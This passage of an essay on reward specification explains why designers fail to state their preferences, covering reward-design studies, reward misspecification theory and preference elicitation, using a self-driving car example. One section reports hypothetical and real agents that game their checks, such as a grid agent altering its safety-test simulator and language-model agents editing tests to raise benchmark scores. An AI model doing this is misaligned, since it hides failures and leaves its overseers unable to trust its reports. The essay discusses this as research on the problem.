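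The further a situation is from ordinary life, the less safe it is to assume that a designer already has a preference about it. If her answers change with the wording of the description, she may have both failed to imagine the situation and have no settled preference about it.

### Wrong about the agent

A designer can also know what she wants and have the right situation in mind, yet write a reward that produces the opposite because she is mistaken about what the agent will do. The main example in *Expectation Alignment* is an agent that can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the agent's supervisor has confused the two. She rewards pressing the switch she believes is safe, so the agent presses it and ends up in the unsafe state.

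Mechergui and Sreedharan use this example to prove that there may be no reward function that both satisfies the designer and works. The same thing can happen with the car. Suppose its reward has a feature for which overtaking setting it uses, A or B, and none for the gap it leaves. The designer believes that A leaves a wide gap, but it leaves a narrow one. If the reward pays $a$ for setting A and $b$ for setting B, then

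$$\text{she thinks the reward is right only if } a > b,$$

$$\text{the car leaves a wide gap only if } b > a.$$

No pair of numbers meets both conditions. The reward that would get her what she wants looks like a mistake to her, so she would change it.

The argument depends on what the reward can measure. In the switch example, the reward scores only actions, and the agent can't act once it reaches the safe state, so the supervisor can reward pressing a switch but not being safe. If she could reward reaching the safe state, the same reward would work even if the agent pressed a different switch from the one she expected, because it would be safe either way. Similarly, a penalty on close passes themselves would work whatever the designer believed about settings A and B. Confusion about the agent therefore does the most damage when a designer rewards the means she expects the agent to use,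 which is also what Knox and colleagues objected to in shaped driving rewards.

Tulli and colleagues' tourist was also mistaken, since he didn't know about the metro, but he would happily have added "through the city centre" to his request, and that would have worked. A designer who has confused the settings will reject the reward that works until someone corrects her.

Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that the agent should look for the states the designer expects it to reach and the states she expects it to avoid, rather than for a true reward. They assume that her reward is a good one for the world as she believes it to be. From that, the agent works out which states every best policy would visit in that world, and which states none of them would visit. The first group contains everything she wants it to reach, and the second contains everything she wants it to avoid, along with many states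 that she doesn't care about. The agent then looks for a policy that visits the whole first group and avoids the whole second group in the real world. If there isn't one, it asks her whether it needs to visit or avoid the states that cause the conflict.

For the designer, the first group includes using setting A and leaving a wide gap, and the second includes using setting B and leaving a narrow gap. The car can't leave a wide gap while using A, so it asks her which matters. She says she doesn't care which setting it uses but does want it to avoid narrow gaps, so it uses B, which leaves a wide one. She gets what she wanted without rewriting the reward or finding out that she had the settings backwards.

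On simulated grids of up to 144 squares, this took an average of 1.4 to 14.3 questions, depending on the task, and less than five minutes of computing. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as evidence of the intended one and asks no questions, violated about one to six expectations per problem. The comparison favored the method that could ask questions, especially since its simulated user never made a mistake. A bigger limitation is that the agent needs to know in advance what the designer believes about it, including her mistaken beliefs. Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest learning these beliefs separately, but in their tests they supply them to the agent.

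### Not yet formed

In all these cases the designer knows what she wants, or would know once she understood the situation. But psychologists have found that people often don't know what they want, and work out a preference when someone asks for one.

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had 173 students choose between pairs of bets with equal or nearly equal expected value. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning \$4 and a 1% chance of losing \$1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning \$16 and a 67% chance of losing \$2. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

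If choosing and pricing measure the same underlying value, the bet someone chooses should also get the higher price. But the students chose the safe bet 51% of the time and gave it the higher price only 12% of the time. 127 of them asked more money for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

The softmax choice model allows for slips, but it doesn't explain the nearly 50–50 choices well, because slips would produce them only if the students hardly cared which bet they got. The students rated the strength of their preferences at 2.9 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and the average was just as high for choices they later contradicted.

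The reversals also occurred when 14 students played for real money and made every decision three times. Students who chose the safe bet then asked more for the long shot 56% of the time, compared with 83% in the first experiment. One student chose the safe bet all three times and put a higher price on the long shot all three times. In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, he said he was satisfied with his answers.

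*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews two decades of attempts to eliminate these reversals. Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, designed an experiment to discredit the finding and controlled for 13 possible objections, but the reversals remained. The usual explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting down too little. When they choose between bets, they have no such starting point and pay more attention to the odds. In a later study, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a cinema pass or a dinner for two, which have less obvious prices.

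Slovic describes an experiment that is close to what a reward designer does. It compared two road safety programmes in Israel, where about 600 people a year died in traffic accidents. Programme X would reduce deaths to 500 a year and cost \$55 million a year, while programme Y would reduce them to 570 and cost \$12 million. When people were asked to choose, 67% picked X. The experimenters gave other people the same figures with one of the four missing and asked them to fill it in so that the programmes were equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for X.

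Programme X saves 70 more lives than the other programme and costs \$43 million more, or about \$614,000 per additional life. Most people's choices between the programmes implied that a life was worth more than that, while nearly everyone who filled in a number implied that it was worth less. According to Slovic, people who are choosing favour the attribute they consider more important, because "it saves more lives" is a good reason and easy to defend. Filling in a number makes them consider the trade-off.

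Our designer both chooses between rides and fills in a number for the close-pass penalty. She chose the patient trip over the close-passing one, which implies a penalty above 5/3. But if asked how many minutes of delay would make up for one close pass, she might well say one minute, and with a penalty of 1 the car goes back to squeezing past cyclists. When the two methods disagree like this, there is no obvious reason to treat one answer as her intended reward and the other as an error.

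The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong similarly argues against assuming that people know their own reward function. He thinks a person has a collection of partial models, which are simplified pictures of particular situations, and clear preferences within each. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives examples such as thinking that one painting is better than another, or not liking to get punched. On this view, anything like a complete reward exists only once someone combines these preferences.

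Armstrong imagines an AI asking a person what they really want. The person says money, and confidently says yes when asked if they are sure, but as in the tea example, this confirmation is useless. An AI that assumes people know their reward function would accept the answer and maximise money. One that assumes they have partial models would go on to describe cases where money doesn't bring what usually goes with it, such as being rich but unable to buy anything, and despised by everyone.

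Some questions have no quick answer even when they are described well. *Simple and composite partial preferences* asks whether ten firefighters should have entered the burning Notre-Dame to save a relic if there was a 10% chance that all of them would die. Most people would have to weigh several things they care about before they had a preference to report. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Armstrong said the first of two core parts of his research project is identifying people's internal models. The second is combining the resulting preferences. As *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises it, he would sort them into levels and combine them from the top level down into one utility function. A different procedure might produce a different function from the same preferences, so the answer would depend partly on the method.

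A study of people who build AI systems offers evidence of this. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) describes a tool that helps people write criteria for judging a language model's output and then has them grade a sample of it. People needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to change those criteria, an effect the paper calls criteria drift. Some criteria seemed to depend on which outputs people had seen, so people couldn't have written them down in advance. Part of the explanation may be that people fail to imagine some kinds of bad answer, even though they can recognise them as bad straight away. But if a grader would have ended up with different criteria after seeing a different sample, the sample helped to form their standards.

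*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that changing only the wording of the question shifted the preferences people expressed, although the effect varied with the task. The paper treats this as an opportunity for designers to choose questions that make people's answers fit the learning algorithm's assumptions. It assumes that a reward function lies behind the answers and that a better question makes it easier to infer. Slovic would doubt that such a function always exists.

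Some trade-offs may have no right answer, even on reflection. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that utility functions don't allow for the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no exchange rate exists between them. If this is true of a cyclist's fright and a passenger's time, any penalty the designer sets is her own decision, with no correct value to check it against.

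### Stable but unspoken

Many preferences are stable, though. It is easy to read too much into the experiments, because Lichtenstein and Slovic matched their bets so that neither was clearly better. If two trips are equally fast but one gives cyclists more room, a designer will pick that one however the question is phrased.

Some experimenters eventually eliminated the reversals with markets in which people repeated their decisions, saw the results and lost a lot of money if they were inconsistent. A defender of stable preferences can say that people revealed their real preferences once they took the task seriously. Slovic can reply that the market trained people to be consistent, which doesn't show that they had a consistent preference to begin with. I don't see how the market results alone could settle this disagreement.

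Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, propose four signs that a particular preference is genuine. People should give the same answer later and when the wording changes, and the preference should predict what they do and fit with their related attitudes. The team looked for the first two signs in two existing sets of ratings, both on 100-point scales.

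The first collection contained 683 cases where someone rated nearly identical exchanges with a language model more than once. In 20% of them, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same short greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the second collection, people rated how harmful various requests were. For pairs of requests that differed only in wording, 71% of people's paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, while 17% were more than 30 points apart. In one extreme case, someone rated one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and a reworded version 0.

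Most ratings in Ghafouri and colleagues' study were fairly stable, although the researchers stress the failures. They examined 44 cases in which ratings of identical material differed by 15 points or more. They judged that the rater had no preference in 25 of these, as with the greeting, and had constructed one on the spot in 14. These counts cover only the inconsistent cases and depend on the researchers' own classification, so they don't mean that most human feedback reflects no real preference.

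The evidence suggests that people are often sure about the direction of a preference but unsure about its size. Our designer would always say she wants more room for cyclists. But a weighted reward also requires a number for how many minutes that room is worth, and she may have to make one up when asked.

### Someone else's preference

The patient trip also suits the cyclists, though nobody asked them what they prefer. The 1 minute 40 seconds or more is the designer's own judgement of how much time is worth giving up to spare someone else the fright of a close pass. The cyclist gains nothing from the faster trip and might refuse to be passed at half a metre, however much time it saved a stranger.

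Consistency tests won't detect this kind of omission. A designer who genuinely doesn't mind close passes can give the same answer every time, under every wording, and act on it when she drives her own car, but the reward she writes still leaves out something that matters to someone else. The tests also don't show whether people mean the same thing by a word. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Similarly, "close" could mean half a metre to a driver and a metre and a half to a cyclist.

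The designer may care about the cyclists and want the car to respect their wishes. Asking her can establish that she defers to them, but only the cyclists can say what distance makes them feel safe. Their answers still don't determine how to weigh their comfort against a passenger's time. Someone has to decide that, because utilities can't be compared between people. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a political question about whose judgements count as human values. Traffic laws sometimes settle it for everyone by setting a minimum passing distance.

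### What there is to discover

Saying that a designer discovers a preference implies that she already had it. That is true when she thought it too obvious to mention. It's close enough to true when she had never imagined the situation, as long as her answer follows from things she already cared about. It's also true when she was wrong about the agent, but what she had then was a desired outcome, and a search for the reward function behind it may find nothing she would accept.

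An unformed preference is different because the questions help create the answer. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993) argued in *Valuing Environmental Resources* that people who survey the value of the environment should act as architects helping to build a defensible view, rather than as archaeologists uncovering an existing one. An engineer following this advice would ask our designer for the penalty both ways, show her that her choice between rides implies more than 5/3 while her own estimate implies 1, and let her decide which she can defend. Slovic adds that different answers can be equally legitimate if people have thought them through. An engineer who asks only one way may never learn that another question would have led to a different penalty and a car that behaves differently.

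If the preference is the cyclist's, more questions to the designer will only give a more precise account of what she thinks about cyclists.

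## Do designers learn their goals only from exploits?

Our designer found out that she minded close passes by riding in a car that made three of them, and that she minded hard braking by riding in one that braked hard six times. It is tempting to conclude that designers learn what they want only when an agent exploits the reward they wrote. The argument for this has five premises:

1. People judge behaviour they can see more reliably than they can list their criteria in advance.
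2. A designer checks a written reward only against the situations she has imagined.
3. An optimiser searches beyond those situations.
4. So the bad behaviour it finds shows her what she left out.
5. Nothing cheaper would have shown her.

Exploits help designers learn what they want, although an exploit can be harder to interpret than the argument implies. But exploits are not the only source, because designers can find many of their omissions more easily in other ways, sometimes before they have trained anything.

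### Judging behaviour and listing criteria

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues think designers forget so many preferences because their surroundings already satisfy them (*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, 2019). A vase's owner, for example, rarely thinks about it until it breaks. The graders in the study by Shankar and colleagues fit the same pattern, since they changed their criteria once they had seen some outputs.

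Writing a reward is also hard for people who know exactly what the goal is. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to write a reward for an agent in a small simulated world, and told them exactly how the agent would be scored. Sixteen of them wrote a reward whose best policy did something other than what the scoring called for. The study did not test whether the same people would have done better at judging the agent by eye, so it does not show that judging behavior is easier than writing a reward.

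Watching also has a weakness, because a ride shows the designer only what happens on that ride. People may well judge a close pass better when they see one, but they can't see how likely a crash was. Her collision penalty makes it worth accepting a crash risk of up to one in 200 to save five minutes. If the car ran that risk on every trip, she could ride in it 20 times and still have a 90% chance of never seeing a crash. She would find the problem faster by calculating the risk that the penalty allows.

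### Checking the situations she imagined

Booth and colleagues used a simulated world called Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it counts as fed only if it ate on the previous step. The goal is to be fed for as many of the 200 steps as possible. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty.

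The participants knew that the food and water would move around, and that their reward had to work wherever the two were. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners.

One participant's reward was (−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1). With this reward, an agent that stands by the water earns about 0.5 per step. If it walks to the food, it earns 1 per step while it eats, for about 10 steps on average before it gets thirsty, so a meal adds about 5 points. It then walks back thirsty and loses about 0.55 per step compared with standing by the water. If the walk is three steps long, it loses less than 2 points, so it does better by going to eat. If the walk is nine steps long, it loses about 5 points, and on most attempts it gets thirsty before it even reaches the food, so the best policy is to stay by the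 water and go hungry.

People who draft contracts have the same trouble. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares them to designers of AI systems, since both have to turn their goals into something that will guide another party's behaviour. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) list some reasons contracts leave gaps: people make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking through every case takes too much effort.

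A designer can check a reward without imagining how an agent will behave. Booth and colleagues found the faulty rewards by listing all 12 arrangements of food and water and calculating the best policy for each. Someone had to think of moving the food, but no one had to foresee that an agent would stand by the water and starve.

### How far an optimiser will go

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a result about a model in which a person cares about a number of attributes of the world but gives a robot a reward that includes only some of them. They assume that she always prefers more of each attribute, that every attribute uses up some of a limited supply of resources, and that the robot keeps increasing its reward for as long as those resources allow.

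If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the reward leaves out will be at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute the reward includes, and score more, so it would not have settled.

The example is a content recommendation system. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and her utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100, which represents limited attention and space. The written reward covers only revenue and quality. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The table applies these formulas to a made-up starting point, with 0 as the lowest possible value.

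| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Written reward | Her utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system makes the designer better off at first, because it starts with too little revenue and quality. After the balanced stage, it makes her worse off. In the last stage, the written reward rises by 0.14 while her utility falls by almost 2.

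The main theorem gives conditions under which her losses have no limit. The first is that, for every level of utility $u$, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least $u$ to her is compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$. The second is that some attribute missing from the reward can fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising any incomplete reward will eventually take her utility below any given level. The second condition matters in the table, because if diversity and well-being could not drop below 2, her utility would end at about 17.6, which is higher than where it started.

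In a published NeurIPS review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), a referee objected that the paper's argument depends heavily on its assumption that people always want more of everything. The referee also restated the main theorem as a near-tautology: utility can fall without limit unless the robot can go arbitrarily far without lowering it.

Our driving example shows what happens when the assumptions fail. An optimiser sacrifices something the reward omits only when doing so increases the reward. The designer's first reward mentioned neither close passes of cyclists nor hard braking. The winning car made three close passes to save time, but it never braked hard, because none of the available plans used hard braking to save more time.

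As one of two remedies, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest making the robot hold constant every attribute that its score leaves out, so that the score can rise only if the human's utility does. A referee pointed out that in a garden with a growing tree, this robot would have to keep cutting the tree back to its original height.

The other remedy is for the person to keep replacing the reward, at each stage rewarding the attributes that would add the most utility per extra unit of resources. At the start of the table, an extra unit spent on revenue or quality gives her seven times as much utility as one spent on diversity or well-being, so she should reward those first two. At the balanced stage, an extra unit adds the same utility for all four, and she should stop. This guarantees an improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for her to keep up. If the robot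 can destroy resources for a tiny gain in its score, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

To follow this procedure, she needs to know what she cares about most at every stage. The same referee objected that people often don't know this, and that someone who knew her whole utility function could simply give it to the robot. The objection also means that the theorem only partly supports the argument about exploits. It supports the premise that an optimiser will go further than the designer had in mind, but the person in the model learns nothing about her goals from watching the optimiser, because she already knew them.

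### How much a designer would have to say

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information a reward must contain to be safe in the hands of an extremely capable agent. They compare two baselines. An agent that acts without any knowledge of the world or of the designer's wishes achieves little and does little harm. A very capable agent that maximises an arbitrary reward does much worse, since it can rearrange the world in ways that nobody wants. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between the two baselines. Their main theorem says that to stay above the threshold $V^\dagger$, the written reward must contain at least this many bits of information about the intended one:

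$$\frac{1}{p} \times d\left(V^\dagger \,\|\, \bar{V} + \tfrac{\bar{\sigma}}{2}\right)$$

Here $\bar{V}$ and $\bar{\sigma}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when a capable agent maximises the best arbitrary reward. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $d$ measures how different two biased coins are, and it grows as safe outcomes become harder to reach by luck. The best chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in, is $p$. If $p$ is small, any one safe outcome will probably be out of the agent's reach, so the designer has to supply a long list of alternatives, with roughly $1/p$ entries.

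Suppose $p$ is one in a million, the threshold is 0.5 and $\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2$ is 0.01. Then $d$ is about 2.3 bits and the reward needs at least 2.3 million bits, which is less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive number of bits for a coding agent because they estimate that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. Their conclusion that a safe reward is out of reach therefore depends on these estimates as much as on the theorem.

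The theorem also assumes that knowing how good one outcome is tells the agent nothing about any other, which isn't true of ordinary preferences. For example, our designer worked out her penalty for close passes from one ride, but it applies on every street in the city. A second theorem relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups, with perfect generalisation within a group and none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the list would still be very long, and they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work. Another result is that even an agent whose reward contains very little information can do better than an uninformed agent, provided the designer limits how hard it optimises.

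The most important condition for learning from exploits is that the designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment and never changes it. Marklund and colleagues expect designers to do better if they can watch the agent, answer its questions and revise the reward. They also say that a designer can usually patch any failure she has identified, but that the problem is how many failures are still to come.

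Their example is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. It reduces outages by loosening the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, and it alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The operator would learn from the resulting blackout, but designers can learn by trial and error only from failures they can tolerate. Our designer could tolerate frightening three cyclists much more easily than killing one.

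### What an exploit reveals

Suppose our designer's car squeezes past three cyclists again. Her reward may have no term for close passes, or the term's weight may be too low, such as 1 instead of 5. Or the weight may be fine, but the sensor that counts close passes may not recognise bicycles. These rides look identical from the passenger seat, but she can tell them apart by checking the car's log. It will show no entry for close passes in the first case, three passes penalised at 1 each in the second, and a count of zero in the third. Only a missing term would mean that she had left something out, and even then she may have known that close passes mattered and forgotten to write it down.

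Some developers of language-model agents have had this kind of surprise. Marklund and colleagues compare the altered grid simulator to recent reports of agents that raised their benchmark scores by changing the tests meant to check their code. They cite ImpossibleBench, a 2026 paper by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini on how readily language models exploit test cases. A developer who catches an agent doing this already knew that she wanted working code, which is why she wrote the tests. She has discovered a fault in her grader, and she should repair it. She might also discover a preference she had never needed to express, such as wanting the agent to admit that it can't solve a problem, but deciding which lesson to draw takes more thought than noticing the exploit.

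Bad behaviour can also come from the learning algorithm. The agent then scores badly on the written reward too, so the behaviour isn't an exploit. Booth and colleagues tested how much a reward's success depends on the learning algorithm. They trained agents ten times on each of 5,196 rewards for Hungry Thirsty, using a simple algorithm called Q-learning, and then repeated the training with different settings.

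The reward (−1, −1, −1, 0.1) did badly with a discount factor of 0.99. Over 1,000 further training runs, the agent was fed for between about 5,000 and 20,000 of its 400,000 steps on average. With a discount factor of 0.8, the same reward kept the agent fed for between about 87,000 and 102,000 steps. Across all the rewards, the ranking under one setting barely predicted the ranking under another. The rank correlations, which would be 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.04 to 0.12.

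Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues compared Q-learning with three deep learning algorithms on 107 rewards written by hand. In the first ten runs, an agent trained on one of these rewards stayed fed for an average of 232,055 steps with the DDQN algorithm and 107 steps with A2C. The gap was smaller in thirty more runs, but DDQN was still clearly ahead. The highest rank correlation between any two algorithms was 0.25.

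A designer who sees a poor result and edits the reward may therefore be fitting it to her algorithm without learning anything about her goals. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 practitioners had used such trial and error to design their most recent reward.

The 30 participants in the observation study had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. They included 17 doctoral students and seven advanced undergraduates, and they thought aloud while they worked. They tried an average of 4.1 different rewards, and 29 of them added bonuses or penalties to help the agent learn, although every available algorithm could learn from the goal alone.

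Booth and colleagues then used three standard algorithms to retrain agents on all the rewards from the 22 participants who had tried several and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of the 22 had rejected a reward that, with at least one algorithm, did much better than their final choice. One participant tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and then submitted one that scored 1,031. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely to work well on other data.

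The recordings also suggest why so many of the rewards were wrong. Most participants (83%) graded how good it was to be in each state, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best, so it should get 1, and that quenching thirst mattered more than hunger, so being hungry but not thirsty should get 0.3. But 0.3 per step adds up to 60 over an episode, and the best policy under this reward is to stand by the water and drink forever. Seeing an agent exploit the reward this way would teach the participant something about how returns work, but nothing about the goal, which they already knew.

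About half of the participants spotted a mistake and said so before they changed their reward, so watching an agent helps people repair what they have written. The study can't show whether watching also helps them discover what they want, because Booth and colleagues gave them the goal. They also tested only one toy problem, and they say their methods would not carry over easily to tasks where nobody can state the goal.

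### Looking for failures on paper

The easiest way for designers to find problems without waiting for an exploit is to read the reward and ask how an agent could score well on it. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) invite readers to try this with a robot waiter that earns 1 for every dish it serves and has a reason to hurry. They identify several problems without needing a robot, including that the waiter might track dirt onto the furniture, knock over a cabinet of wine, keep serving when the power goes out, or split each dish into several smaller ones.

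Our designer could have done the same with her first reward function, which rewards saved minutes and penalises only collisions. She could have asked how a driver in a hurry saves time without hitting anything. Most passengers could have told her that such a driver speeds and tailgates. Knox and colleagues' sanity checks give designers a routine for reading reward functions this way.

A reader still has to think of the failure, so this works best for behaviour that resembles something people already do. It would probably have caught the jerky driving as well as the close passes. It is less likely to catch failures like the cars stopping on the ramp in Pan and colleagues' simulator, because no human driver does that.

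### Preferences in the state of the world

Shah and colleagues found that designers can also learn what people want from the state of a place, since people have usually lived there before a robot arrives and arranged it to suit themselves. This information doesn't depend on the designer's imagination. In their example, Alice sends a robot to a purple door and forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. The vase is still intact even though Alice has been walking around the room. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have broken it by now.

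The method turns this into a calculation:

1. Choose a weight for each feature of the room, such as the number of broken vases.
2. Work out how Alice would have behaved with those weights, using the softmax choice model.
3. Add up the probabilities of all the past trajectories that would have left the room as the robot finds it.
4. Adjust the weights to make that total larger, and repeat until it stops growing.

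If $s_0$ is the state the robot finds and $\theta$ is the set of weights, the quantity to maximise is

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past} \mid \theta).$$

As a simplified example, suppose the vase would survive with probability 0.99 if Alice cares about it and 0.3 if she doesn't. If the two are equally likely beforehand, finding the vase intact raises the probability that she cares from 50% to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.3), or 77%. If the vase stands in a corner she never visits, it might survive with probability 0.98 even if she doesn't care. Finding it intact then raises the probability that she cares to only 50.3%.

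Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. They added the inferred reward to the written one and compared the result with three alternatives: following the written reward alone, penalising any change to the room, and penalising changes that put other states out of reach.

| Test | Written reward alone | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost options | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
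| Don't break a vase on the route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Don't break a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pick apples, with no stated task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries, unasked | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Don't break a vase that Alice never went near | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot penalized for any change broke the toy train to keep it where it was. A robot that infers preferences avoids that mistake because it can work out which changes Alice wanted. Two apples in a basket are evidence that she picked them, and a running train and a missing battery are evidence that she used the battery to keep the train going.

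The method failed on the distant vase when the robot knew exactly where Alice had started. It succeeded when the robot had to consider every possible starting point, because some routes from those points would have taken her through the vase.

The robot also needs a rough estimate of how long Alice has been there. If the estimate is too short, the robot learns little. If it is too long, the robot still learns what to avoid but underestimates her interest in apples, since someone who picks two apples in 100 steps doesn't seem to want them much.

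These tests gave the robot a great deal of help, because it had an exact model of its world and a list of features written by the researchers. The method could put a weight on broken vases, which Alice had left out of her reward, only because the researchers had listed them. The inferred reward also tends to favour leaving things as they are, while the written reward usually favours a change. Shah and colleagues added the two together with an adjustable weight, but they suggest that the robot might do better to ask Alice about the conflict.

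*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, by Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), extends the method to simulated robots with too many possible states to list. Their program learns to simulate backwards from the state it observes, to estimate what happened, and then forwards, to see what the current reward would produce. It adjusts the reward until the two match. It also learns its own features from data on how the robot can move. In some cases the program could reproduce a skill from a single snapshot, such as a two-legged running robot balancing on its front leg, although the snapshot came from a robot that had already mastered the skill. A snapshot of ordinary life may be less reliable. Lindner and colleagues point out that a messy room doesn't show that its occupant likes mess, because he may have been too busy to tidy it.

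How much a robot can learn this way depends on whether the behaviour leaves a trace. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a clean carpet beside a paved path, where the lack of footprints is evidence that people have avoided walking on the carpet. In the case of our designer's car, a collision leaves a dent, but a close pass leaves the road unchanged. A kerb between the cars and the bicycles would be better evidence, because someone made the effort to build it, although it would reflect the city's preferences and not necessarily hers.

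Some omissions will escape both methods because nobody thinks of them and they leave no trace. An agent may well be the first to find them, but it can do so in a simulator, and designers can use methods that deliberately search for failures. The designer would still have to recognise the failure when she saw it, and she might not if the simulator showed a cyclist as a grey box half a metre from another grey box.

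## Preference elicitation by asking questions

A designer can also find out about a preference before any car has acted against it, if someone asks her the right question. Her answers are evidence about the weights in her intended reward, and most methods collect that evidence in a loop:

1. List the features, and give every candidate set of weights a prior probability.
2. Choose a query, usually a pair of trajectories to compare.
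3. Record the designer's answer.
4. Update and rescale the candidates' probabilities, as with the garden robot's grass weight.
5. Return to step 2, unless no further answer would change the policy enough to justify bothering her.

The agent then follows the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over the candidates according to their probabilities.

### One question about cyclists

Suppose an engineer knows that a minute of travel costs our designer 1 point. He doesn't know whether a close pass costs her 0 or 5, and considers the two equally likely. He asks her to choose between the patient plan and the close-passing plan. The patient plan scores −20 either way, while the close-passing plan scores −15 if the penalty is 0 and −30 if it is 5. At sensitivity 1, the softmax choice model gives

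$$P(\text{patient} \mid 0) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{5}} \approx 0.007, \qquad P(\text{patient} \mid 5) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10}} \approx 0.99995.$$

She picks the patient plan, so the posterior probability of 5 is 0.99995 / (0.99995 + 0.007), or about 0.99.

One answer is enough here because the engineer considered only two penalties, and they are far apart. If he had started with 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 as equally likely penalties, the same answer would have given them probabilities of about 0.2%, 4%, 26%, 35% and 35%. He still wouldn't know the penalty, but he could probably stop asking if the car only ever had to choose between these two plans. The patient plan is better at any penalty of 2 or more, and those penalties now have a combined probability of 96%. If three close passes could save 20 minutes on another route, he would have to ask more questions, because she would accept the passes at a penalty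 of 5 (15 points in total) but not at 10 (30 points).

The method also depends on the engineer thinking of the right question. He had already put close passes on his list of features and knew to show her a trip with cyclists. If his list had contained only minutes and collisions, none of her answers could have given close passes a weight, and the loop would have treated her choice of the slower trip as a mistake. The same problem can still occur with hard braking, which isn't on his list, so the car may drive jerkily even though she answered his question perfectly.

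### Kinds of question

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, ask people to compare two trajectories because this is easier than demonstrating a behaviour or giving it a numerical reward. Many people can't do either for an aggressive driving manoeuvre, for example. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, contrasts rating a manoeuvre's safety from 1 to 10 with simply judging whether it is more or less safe than another.

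A comparison is easy to answer, but each answer yields at most one bit of information, enough to halve a list of equally likely candidate reward functions. Singling out one candidate from 1,000 therefore takes at least ten answers, and usually more. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, call learning from comparisons very inefficient for this reason, and combine comparisons with demonstrations. Other kinds of question can reveal more per answer, but they have drawbacks.

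| Query | Example | What the answer can reveal | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | Which of these two trips do you prefer? | A limit on an exchange rate | Watching two trips for at most one bit |
| Ranking | Put these three trips in order | Up to 2.6 bits | Watching and remembering more trips |
| Slider | How much better is the patient trip? | The strength of a preference | Using the scale consistently |
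| Numerical trade-off | How many minutes would you give up to avoid one close pass? | The weight itself | Producing a number that may contradict her choices |
| Question about a feature | Did the gap to the cyclist affect your choice? | The reason for a choice | Someone has to have listed the feature |
| Open question | How should the car behave around other people? | Concerns missing from the list | Someone has to turn her words into features and weights |

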